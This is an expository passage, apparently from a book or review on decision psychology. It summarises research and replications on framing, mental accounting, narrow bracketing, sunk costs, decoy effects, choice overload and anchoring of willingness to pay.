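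Collins agrees with much of this criticism but still finds the evidence from risky bets stronger than the evidence from mugs. Ordinary risk aversion does not easily explain why people refuse favourable bets of a few hundred dollars, because anyone cautious enough about their total wealth to refuse them would also have to refuse extremely good larger bets. Loss aversion explains these refusals more easily, but prospect theory implies that loss aversion should also appear when the stakes are small.

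Some evidence suggests that loss aversion is a lasting trait. When Chapman and colleagues questioned the same people six months apart, measures of risk attitudes and loss aversion from the two sessions correlated at between 0.33 and 0.44. Two of the three measures of loss aversion also correlated fairly well with each other (0.49), but only weakly with the third (0.13 and 0.20). People seem to differ in how they treat losses, but a λ estimated from one kind of question poorly predicts how the same person will answer another kind.

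## The disease problem and the lost theatre ticket: framing and mental accounts

Loss aversion depends on what people count as a loss, and a change of wording can alter that. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it. A group of 152 students read that the programmes would have these results:

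- A: 200 people will be saved.
- B: a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved, but a two-thirds chance that none will.

Another 155 students read these:

- C: 400 people will die.
- D: a one-third chance that none will die, but a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

If 200 of the 600 people at risk live, 400 die, so C describes the same programme as A, and D the same one as B. But 72% of students chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and only 22% when they read about deaths. This is the best-known example of a framing effect, in which changing the description of the options changes people's choices even though the outcomes stay the same.

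Prospect theory explains the result by a shift in the reference point. The word "saved" leads people to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "die" leads them to start from no deaths and count victims as losses. The theory's 1992 formulas come from choices about money, but they show how this shift could reverse people's preferences. Saving 200 people has a value of 200^0.88, or 106. Saving 600 has a value of 278, but a one-third chance gets a weight of 0.336, so the gamble is worth only 94 and the sure option is better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the sure loss of 400 people counts as 195. The two-thirds chance of losing 600 gets a weight of 0.564 and counts as 157, so the gamble looks less bad. Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because neither version mixes gains with losses.

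### How well the effect replicates

The effect is among the most reliable in psychology, although it is usually smaller than it was in 1981. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. That gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the original 50.

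The largest test of the disease problem took place during a real epidemic. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 88,181 people in 47 countries, who responded between March and May 2020 and imagined the disease in their own country. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.69, enough to raise the share choosing the sure option from 35% to 65%, compared with 0.60 in an earlier project with 36 samples. Rachev and colleagues had predicted an increase because anxiety should make people more sensitive to wording, and more stressed participants did show slightly larger effects. But participants came through social media, nearly three quarters were women, and the effect among men was no larger than before the pandemic. The effect also varied considerably between countries.

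In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans about relaxing COVID restrictions, rather than about the original imaginary disease, and found little framing effect. The gap between the two versions of the question was only about 5 points, which could be chance. This result looks like an exception, because most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that he compared it with were at least as large as the pre-pandemic benchmark. Gaines had also changed the wording. One version described saving "200 of those 600 people," which may have made the arithmetic more obvious, but responses to the version about deaths differed most from the original results.

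### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

"200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people naturally read it as "at least 200 people will be saved," and read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die." On these readings, the sure option is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so someone with stable preferences would choose A and D.

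In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that this explanation is complete, because similar effects occur with money. In a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article, some people received 1,000 and chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. Others received 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The possible final sums were the same, yet most of the first group took the sure gain and most of the second gambled. Hardly anyone would read a sure gain of 500 as "at least 500."

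Another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people reduce each option to a rough gist. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, the choice becomes "some people will be saved" against "some will be saved or none will," which favours the sure option. When they are described in terms of deaths, it becomes "some people will die" against "some will die or none will," which favours the gamble. Both comparisons depend on the word "none," and the framing effect usually disappears when experimenters leave out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because a zero outcome adds nothing to a gamble's value.

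If people rely on gist, skill with numbers should not protect them from framing effects. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, found these effects in 259 certified public accountants as well as in 648 students, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. The accountants were no more resistant to the effect in a business problem than in the disease problem.

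In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou tested how much the missing information matters by varying how each option was described. In their 2024 experiment, 906 online participants and 521 students made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each description gave only the option's good side, only its bad side, or both. The table shows three ways of describing the sure option when the gamble is described in full, using the numbers from the disease problem.

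| "Saved" version | "Die" version | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 400 die | Usual direction |
| 200 saved and 400 not saved | 200 do not die and 400 die | Usual direction, about half as large |
| 400 not saved | 200 do not die | Reversed |

The reversal is hard to reconcile with prospect theory. If the words "saved" and "die" set the reference point, adding "not" to the sentence should leave that point unchanged.

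Most earlier studies had found no framing effect when both options were described in full, which suggested that missing information caused the whole effect. DeKay and Dou did find one, but only 97 of their participants saw full descriptions. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom saw full descriptions. He also varied which option came first. People who saw full descriptions still showed the effect, at about half its standard size.

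This is strong evidence that the "at least" reading explains only part of the effect, since people who read that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not have little reason to hope for more survivors. It is also a problem for fuzzy-trace theory, because the gist of a full description should be the same in both versions. DeKay had more success with a model in which negated phrases carry less weight. Perhaps "400 people will not be saved" sounds less terrible than "400 people will die," so even a full description emphasizes the outcome it states without a negation. He had not preregistered this model, so it still needs an independent test.

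### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, call this information leakage. Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of people described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five.

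Listeners can draw information from a speaker's choice of frame. In one experiment, people poured water from a full glass into an empty one and were then asked to hand over either the "half-empty" or the "half-full" glass. They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for the half-empty one. A patient who hears a treatment's death rate rather than its survival rate may likewise have some reason to suspect that the treatment is worse than usual, in which case reacting to the wording would be sensible.

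The evidence is weaker for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. "200 people will be saved" may therefore hint that the speaker recommends the programme. But most participants described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas the original problem uses the same word for both options. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown why describing both options in terms of lives saved should count as recommending the sure one.

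They also argue that a person may have no settled preference between the programmes. Someone who cares about both saving lives for certain and giving everyone a chance may not have decided how to weigh the two. If she chooses A under one wording and D under the other, neither choice has to be a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky had written that people regret such inconsistencies, but they reported no data. In experiments Deborah Frisch published in 1993, between 31% and 53% of the people who answered the two versions differently did not think they should have given the same answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions and then arguments for and against consistency. About 20% had shown a framing effect, and the arguments hardly changed anyone's view of whether the effect was reasonable.

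A less famous problem from 1981 avoids most of these difficulties of interpretation. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who got past this stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Overall, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When another group saw the choice in that form, 42% took the $30 option. In the two-stage version 74% took it, about as many as when the $30 was certain (78%). One participant in ten played for real money. People seem to have ignored the opening stage because it was the same for both options, and then treated the $30 as if it were guaranteed. That is close to the reasoning Savage used to defend expected utility theory, but people don't apply it when each option's overall chance is given as a single number.

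### The lost ticket

Framing also affects which gains and losses people consider together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and discovering that they had lost a $10 note. Of these, 88% said they would still buy the ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. In both cases a person is $10 poorer and can see the play for a further $10.

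The proposed explanation is that people keep mental accounts, as if they had separate budgets for different purposes. They charge the second ticket to the account for the play, so the play now seems to cost $20. The lost note does not belong to that account, so it has little effect on the decision.

A similar thing happens with discounts. People imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total, and learning that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sold the calculator for $5 less. 68% said they would make the trip when the calculator cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125. The trip saves $5 either way, so people must be comparing the saving with the price of the calculator. Prospect theory's value function predicts this, because the difference between paying $10 and $15 feels larger than the difference between paying $120 and $125.

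Mental accounts can be useful. Someone who tends to overspend might limit herself to $10 a week for entertainment and refuse to replace a lost ticket because she wants to keep to that limit. It is harder to think of a similar defence for driving across town to save $5 on a cheap calculator but not on an expensive one.

### Two reasonable choices that make a bad pair

Considering decisions separately can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman presented 150 people with two decisions and told them to look at both before answering. One was between A and B:

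- A: a sure gain of $240.
- B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing.

The other was between C and D:

- C: a sure loss of $750.
- D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing.

As prospect theory predicts, 84% chose A and 87% chose D. The most common pair was A and D, which 73% of people chose, while only 3% chose B and C. But each person receives the outcomes of both decisions, so the sums have to be added:

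| Chance | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 240 + 0 = $240 | 1,000 − 750 = $250 |
| 75% | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

B and C together dominate A and D, because they offer the same chances of winning and losing but leave the person $10 better off either way. When another 86 people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one. Many people still chose the worse pair when real money was at stake. In a version with amounts one-fiftieth as large, which one participant in ten played for real, 60% chose A and D and 6% chose B and C.

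This result is harder to excuse than the one in the disease problem. A person who has not decided how much risk she is willing to take may reasonably choose either option in each decision, but no attitude to risk justifies giving up $10 for nothing. Everyone made the same choice in the combined version, which suggests that people agree that the $10 should not be given up.

Economists use the term "narrow bracketing" for judging each decision separately. In 2009 Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the problem in a laboratory with real stakes, and 28% of participants chose the dominated pair. The rate was higher in a representative survey with large imaginary sums. Many more people may bracket narrowly than make this mistake, because someone who judges the decisions separately but dislikes all risk would choose A and C, which no other pair dominates. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that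 89% of people bracket narrowly. They also proved that anyone who does so will choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, unless her wealth does not affect her willingness to take a given risk.

Andrew Ellis and David Freeman pointed out that such experiments show that people fail to combine their decisions, but not that they treat each one in complete isolation (narrow bracketing). They designed tests to distinguish the two, using investments, divisions of money between other people, and a shopping task in which they set the value of each purchase. Between 40% and 43% of participants behaved exactly as narrow bracketing predicts, and between 0% and 16% as full combination predicts. After allowing for how easily each model could fit the data by chance, they classified 74% of people as narrow bracketers and 13% as broad ones. Unsettled preferences cannot explain the results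 of the shopping task, because participants had the payment formula in front of them and still failed to maximize their payment.

These findings make it harder to measure attitudes to risk with small gambles. A person who turns down a favourable $10 bet in a laboratory may be treating it as the only risk she will ever face. Her choice then depends as much on how she groups her decisions as on how much risk she wants.

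### Money already spent

Mental accounts might also lead people to let past spending affect a decision. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last one. The gambler could see the bet on its own, as a gain of $140 or a loss of $10, or include the day's losses and see it as a chance to break even. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when trying to escape a loss, and Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

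The $140 is a sunk cost, meaning it is gone whatever the gambler does next. The usual advice is to ignore such costs, but people often don't. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer published an experiment with 60 people who had come to buy season tickets for a university theatre. Some paid the full $15, and others received an unexpected discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 discount group. The groups did not differ reliably in the second half of the season.

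Since the discounts were random and unexpected, the people who paid more were not simply keener on theatre. But those who saved $7 went about as often as those who saved $2, and they should have gone less often if people were trying to get their money's worth. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less valuable.

Later results are mixed. In the project that repeated the disease problem in 36 samples, people also imagined holding a ticket for a football match on a freezing day. They were more inclined to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, but the effect was about half as large as in the disease problem. When Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold water purifier in Zambia and gave buyers surprise discounts, they found no good evidence that people who had paid more were more likely to use it. The effect seems easier to find in imagined choices than in what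 people do with things they have bought.

Honouring a sunk cost can also be reasonable. Someone who has forgotten why she bought something may take the price she paid as a sign that she had good reasons. Another person may want others to see that she finishes what she starts, or may pay for a year at the gym because she knows the thought of wasting the money will make her go.

Partial preferences provide a further reason to consider money already spent, as McKenzie and colleagues briefly mention. Suppose a woman cannot rank an evening at the theatre against an evening at home, even when the theatre costs $15. She buys a ticket, which is reasonable. That evening she still cannot rank the two, so staying at home seems reasonable as well. But then she will have spent $15 and stayed at home, which is clearly worse than never having bought the ticket. She can avoid this by treating her earlier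 choice as settled and going to the play. Once spent, the $15 should make no difference to someone with a complete and stable ranking, but for someone without one, remembering it can prevent a series of reasonable choices from leaving her worse off, as happened to the stamp collector who paid 30 cents to get her own stamp back.

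## Adding options to a menu: decoys and choice overload

Someone who prefers fish to steak should not switch to steak just because the restaurant also serves chicken. Experiments since the early 1980s suggest that people sometimes make this kind of switch. Psychologists call it a context effect when the other available options change a person's choice between two of them. Much of the research comes from marketing, because a shop can easily add a product to its shelves.

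### Three ways to add a beer

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer, a pair that Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, used in an experiment. One costs $1.90 and has a quality rating of 65, and the other costs $2.80 and has a rating of 75. On a grid of price against quality, neither beats the other. The shop could now add a third beer in one of three places:

- A dominated beer, at $3.10 with a rating of 75, costs more than the $2.80 beer and is no better. If this decoy draws customers to the $2.80 beer, that is the attraction effect.
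- An extreme beer, at $3.70 with a rating of 85, turns the $2.80 beer into the middle option. If the $2.80 beer then gains on the $1.90 beer, that is the compromise effect.
- A near-copy, at $2.85 with a rating of 76, competes mainly with the $2.80 beer. If the $2.80 beer therefore loses ground to the $1.90 beer, that is the similarity effect.

The invented shares in this table show what each effect might look like if customers had at first split evenly:

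| Third beer | Buy the $1.90 beer | Buy the $2.80 beer | Buy the third beer | $2.80 beer's share of the original two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Dominated | 40% | 58% | 2% | 59% |
| Extreme | 30% | 45% | 25% | 60% |
| Near-copy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

The last column changes every time, but only the dominated beer raises the share of all customers who buy the $2.80 beer. That breaks a condition called regularity, which says that adding an option should never make another option more popular:

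P(x chosen from a menu) ≥ P(x chosen from the same menu with options added)

Regularity follows from stable rankings. A customer who picks the $2.80 beer from three must like it better than both of the others, so she would also have picked it from two. Adding a third beer therefore can't bring it new customers, though it may take some away. This holds for a whole population, however much tastes differ. It also holds with the noise in the logit rule, because each added option makes all the others less likely to be chosen. Noise could produce a violation only if the third beer changed how often people made mistakes.

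The other two rows are easier to reconcile with stable preferences. We would expect the similarity effect if half the customers want quality and don't care which of two nearly identical beers they get. It refutes only models in which a new option takes customers from all the old ones in proportion to their shares. In the compromise row, most of the extreme beer's customers would otherwise have bought the cheapest one. That is odd, but some people might want either the best beer or the cheapest.

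Even a violation of regularity does not always mean that someone is choosing inconsistently. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on a menu may order the second most expensive, then switch to the dish she had avoided if the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Like the guest who declines the last apple, she follows a consistent rule that depends on what else is available.

### The first experiments

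Huber, Payne and Puto first reported the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, brands of photographic film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. Adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9 percentage points. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys.

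The size of the effect depended on where they put the decoy. One of their pairs was a $1.80 beer rated 50 and a $2.60 beer rated 70. To help the cheaper beer, they could add another at $1.80 rated only 40, which might make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Decoys of this kind raised the favoured option's share by 13 points. A decoy at $2.20 rated 50 might draw attention to price, but decoys of that kind added only 4 points. Lowering the decoy's rating to 30 worked no better than lowering it to 40, which weakens the idea that a wider range makes the gap look smaller.

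When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was only 3 points. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson gave 372 students similar problems. His results for the two beers show regularity failing in both directions:

| Menu | Chose the $1.90 beer | Chose the $2.80 beer |
|---|---|---|
| The two beers alone | 31% | 69% |
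| With a $2.20 beer rated 65 | 43% | 55% |
| With a $3.10 beer rated 75 | 19% | 77% |

A rule against buying the most expensive beer could explain the last row but not the row above it, because adding the $2.20 beer leaves the $2.80 beer the most expensive and the $1.90 beer the cheapest.

He also predicted and found the compromise effect. Options were on average 17.5 points more popular when they were in the middle. In the clearest case, two groups of students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. The questionnaire also described a third battery, different for each group, that students could not choose. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour one, but only 40% did when it lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk.

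Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for reasons. A student who doesn't know how much a better beer is worth to her can still see that the $2.80 beer beats the $3.10 one, which gives her a reason to choose it. On this account, people should rely on such reasons more when they expect to defend their choices. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their decisions, and the attraction effect was larger among them, though the compromise effect was not. His explanation is close to Slovic's account of constructed preferences, in which people use whatever strategy lets them decide. It applies only when preferences are partial, because someone who knew exactly what quality was worth to her wouldn't need such a reason to decide.

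### Photographs, diluted drinks and mouldy oranges

Few shoppers see quality expressed as a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether the attraction effect survives without such numbers. In 27 of them, people could see, touch or taste at least one feature of the options, or read about it in words. For example, they drank cherry and grape Kool-Aid, with a diluted version of one flavour as the decoy, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose among an apple, an orange and a mouldy orange. None of these 27 studies produced a significant attraction effect, whereas four of the five that used only numbers did.

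In some studies Frederick and colleagues kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one feature. The figures are the shares of people choosing the option that the decoy should have helped:

| Options | Presentation | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | Quality ratings | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photographs of the picture | 53% | 35% |
| Gambles | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
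| Gambles | Shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |

The fall from 53% to 35% was not quite statistically significant, and it did not replicate when about 4,000 web users answered the television question, though the effect with ratings did. In another study, people looked at the wheels and wrote down each probability before choosing, and the decoy still didn't help the option it was meant to favor.

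They also failed to reproduce a famous example from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational* (2008). Ariely reported that adding an unattractive magazine subscription raised the share of his business students choosing the most expensive one from 32% to 84%. Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded, and the effect was smaller with pictures and verbal descriptions.

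Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto replied that the effect matters as a test of rational choice theory, and that nobody should expect it everywhere. They argued that a decoy cannot do much if people already firmly prefer one of the original options, and that it will not work if people don't notice it is inferior or are disgusted by it. This is a reasonable defence against the mouldy orange, and it also fits the hotel rooms, where 13% of people chose the supposed decoy and so presumably did not think it inferior. It fits the gambles less well, because hardly anyone who saw the wheels chose the decoy. People could evidently tell that it was worse, but it still had no effect.

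Sometimes a decoy drives people away from the option it resembles, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. When they added "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a choice between two bottled waters, the share choosing Volvic, also a spring water, fell from 70% to 52%, while the rival water's share rose from 30% to 46%. That rise shows that repulsion can break regularity too. Simonson has suggested that a bad option can taint similar ones, as a mouldy orange reminds people that oranges go mouldy.

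A decoy can also push people away from the option it resembles without causing disgust. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, had 55 people choose among lotteries with two equally likely prizes, shown as partly filled bars. Adding a slightly worse lottery pushed people towards the option it resembled less. The same happened when they only had to say which option's bars were fullest. Eye-tracking showed that the effect was weaker when people mostly compared the options one feature at a time, as they can easily do in a table of numbers.

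### Which results have lasted

The attraction and compromise effects persist, but the evidence that they violate regularity is weaker than the early studies suggest. Cai and Pleskac's *Where are the context effects?* (2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three context effects reliably changed the relative shares of the original options, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected absolute shares, which are what regularity restricts. Nearly all the studies also placed the options in similar positions on the grid.

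In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people using a plan the journal had accepted in advance. Participants chose among products in six categories of consumer goods, described by either numbers or bar graphs. The attraction effect was robust overall. Its size depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the options were arranged in rows or columns.

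That last result was a surprise because Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, had reviewed studies in which swapping the rows and columns of a table nearly eliminated the attraction effect and reversed the compromise effect. The new study makes the attraction effect look more robust than that, but it does not answer Frederick and colleagues, because a bar graph is very different from a photograph or a drink. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, propose that only some kinds of visual information support the effect. The main test of Hasan and colleagues also compared three-option menus with each other, so it shows that the decoy changes relative shares but does not by itself show a violation of regularity.

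Decoys can also influence judgements that have nothing to do with preference. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, showed students three rectangles and asked which was the largest. Two had the same area, and the third, the decoy, was slightly smaller but similar in shape to one of them. Students picked the rectangle that resembled the decoy more often than the other one. Frederick and colleagues could not replicate this, but several later studies did. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth report that the effect appears when the rectangles stand in a row and reverses when they form a triangle. The usual models of how evidence builds up during a decision don't predict that layout should matter. Since people don't need to construct a preference to judge a rectangle's size, at least part of the effect may come from how they compare things.

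The timing of the attraction effect is also in dispute. In *Fast Then Slow*, Crosetto and Gaudeul paid people to choose quickly among options with a measurable value, and let them revise their choice later. People favoured the dominating option in the first few seconds and then changed their minds, until the effect disappeared or became much smaller. It survived only when the original options were equally good. But Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth describe eight experiments in which slower choices showed a larger attraction effect than faster ones, and others in which a strict deadline weakened it.

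These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most experiments record a single answer, so researchers see only the period in which the effect is growing. Crosetto and Gaudeul kept recording choices after the first answer, and their participants had a reason to correct it because one option was worth more. People choosing between beers have no such value to discover. But the effect persisted among equally good options, which agrees with Huber, Payne and Puto's reply and with Simonson's account, since both expect decoys to matter most when a person has no clear preference.

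Evidence from real purchases remains scarce. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in leading marketing journals. The tests have become more realistic, but many still involve no economic consequences for the people choosing. The attraction and compromise effects have the best support in realistic settings.

### Twenty-four jams

A long menu might also put people off choosing at all. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the standard example in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket and switched every hour between displaying 24 jams and displaying 6. Anyone who stopped received a coupon for $1 off a jar.

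| | 24 jams | 6 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who passed | 242 | 260 |
| Stopped at the table | 145 (60%) | 104 (40%) |
| Bought jam, of those who stopped | 4 (3%) | 31 (30%) |
| Bought jam, of all who passed | 2% | 12% |

The larger display attracted more people but sold far less jam. The smaller display also sold more jam per person who walked past, so even if the larger one attracted more casual visitors who never meant to buy anything, this cannot explain the whole difference. In another of their experiments, people who had chosen from 6 chocolates were more satisfied with their choice than people who had chosen from 30. They were also more likely to take chocolates instead of money as payment (48% compared with 12%).

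Choice overload is related to the attraction effect, because buying nothing is also an option. If adding 18 jams to a display of six raises the share of people who buy nothing, it violates regularity, just as adding a decoy does. A shopper who has a full ranking of the jams and prefers one of the six to buying nothing should still prefer that jam to buying nothing when there are 24.

But she might have to find it first, which takes effort, and she can know what she likes and still decide not to bother. The economist Emir Kamenica has offered another explanation that is consistent with stable preferences. A shop with room for only a few flavours will stock the popular ones, so someone who knows little about jam can safely pick any of them. If she picks from a long row of flavours, she is more likely to get something strange. As with the host who offered tea or cocaine, she can learn something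 from the menu itself.

It would help to know how often choice overload happens before choosing among these explanations. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd published a meta-analysis of 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost zero (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied a lot. In some experiments more options put people off, and in others people preferred having more. Scheibehenne had started by trying to repeat the jam and chocolate studies, but had not found the effect.

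Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued in 2015 that an average of this kind hides the conditions under which overload occurs. Their own meta-analysis covered 99 observations from about 7,200 people and identified four:

- The decision is difficult, for example because people have little time or must justify their choice.
- The options are hard to compare, or none of them stands out.
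- People are unsure what they want.
- People want to decide with as little effort as possible.

When they took these conditions into account, they did find a significant overload effect. This plausibly reconciles the results, but many of the studies came from researchers who were already looking for such conditions, and results that confirm a prediction are easier to publish. The list of conditions would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which of a new set of menus would put people off.

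The dispute about decoys is closer to being settled than the one about choice overload. Researchers can produce the attraction effect fairly reliably with a table of numbers, and they disagree about how far it extends to other formats. No one has found an equally reliable way to produce choice overload, and it doesn't seem to be a common complaint. Elena Reutskaja, Iyengar and two colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 people in six countries for a study published in 2022. In every country except the United States, people complained more often of having too little choice than too much.

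Chernev and his colleagues' condition most relevant to constructed preferences is being unsure what one wants. A shopper who came in for apricot jam is more likely to find it among 24 flavours than among 6, and can ignore the rest. A shopper with no favourite has to work out what she likes at the table, and each extra jar gives her more to consider. The same display could therefore help the first shopper and hinder the second, and the average effect across both might well be near zero.

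## Pricing wine and migratory birds: anchors and insensitivity to scope

A shopper with no favourite jam may also not know what a jar is worth to her, so any number she sees might sway her, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them how many African nations belonged to the United Nations. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped at a higher number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether random numbers also affect what people will pay for things.

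### Bidding with a social security number

They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars. They then stated their willingness to pay (WTP). Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table shows the average bids for four of the products, with the students grouped by their digits:

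| Last two digits | Average wine | Rare wine | Cordless keyboard | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $11.73 | $16.09 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $14.45 | $22.45 | $26.82 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $12.55 | $18.09 | $29.27 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $15.45 | $24.55 | $34.55 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $27.91 | $37.55 | $55.64 | $20.64 |

Students with the highest digits bid two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. But every group, and over 95% of students, bid more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the starting price is arbitrary but people set later prices sensibly relative to it.

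They explain it with the example of a hypothetical student whose number ends in 25. She would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Both ranges include $25, so her preferences do not determine whether she should buy at that price. If she says yes to the average wine and wants to be consistent, she must value it at $25 or more, and the rare wine at more than that. If she says no, both prices might be lower.

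This makes it harder to treat consistency as evidence of a stable ranking, because someone who remembers her earlier answers and tries not to contradict them will look consistent even if her first answer was arbitrary.

### The price of an unpleasant noise

The students may not have known much about keyboards or wine. In their next experiments, Ariely and colleagues therefore used an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before pricing it and which has no market price. They played a 30-second high-pitched tone to 132 people and asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Each person then stated the smallest payment they would accept (WTA) to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each duration.

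The average price was 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 60 cents after the 50-cent question. People in both groups asked for more money to hear longer tones, and the gap between the groups lasted through all nine rounds. The gap also persisted in an auction where people could see each other's bids, while the bids within each group converged around that group's own arbitrary price.

A further experiment, with tones ten times as long and social security numbers as anchors, shows how much depends on the first price. Some people priced 100 seconds first, then 300, then 600, while others priced them in the opposite order.

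| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

People who began with the longest tone asked for only 37% more than those who began with the shortest, though the longest lasted six times as long. The same people responded much more to duration once they had their own earlier price to compare with.

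The anchors changed people's prices for the noise but not how unpleasant they found it compared with other things. When people ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their rankings did not depend on their social security numbers. Trouble translating dislike into money may explain part of this, but anchors also had an effect when no money was involved. Ariely and colleagues had people trade the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would endure an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would endure 162.

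### Smaller effects in later experiments

Other researchers have often found much weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used products like the original ones but took their anchors from a computer's random number generator. When 78 students in Los Angeles stated the most they would pay, the correlations between anchors and prices were all close to zero, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. When another 79 students stated selling prices, only one of the six products showed a significant correlation (0.21). A separate group's prices for simple lotteries showed no significant anchoring.

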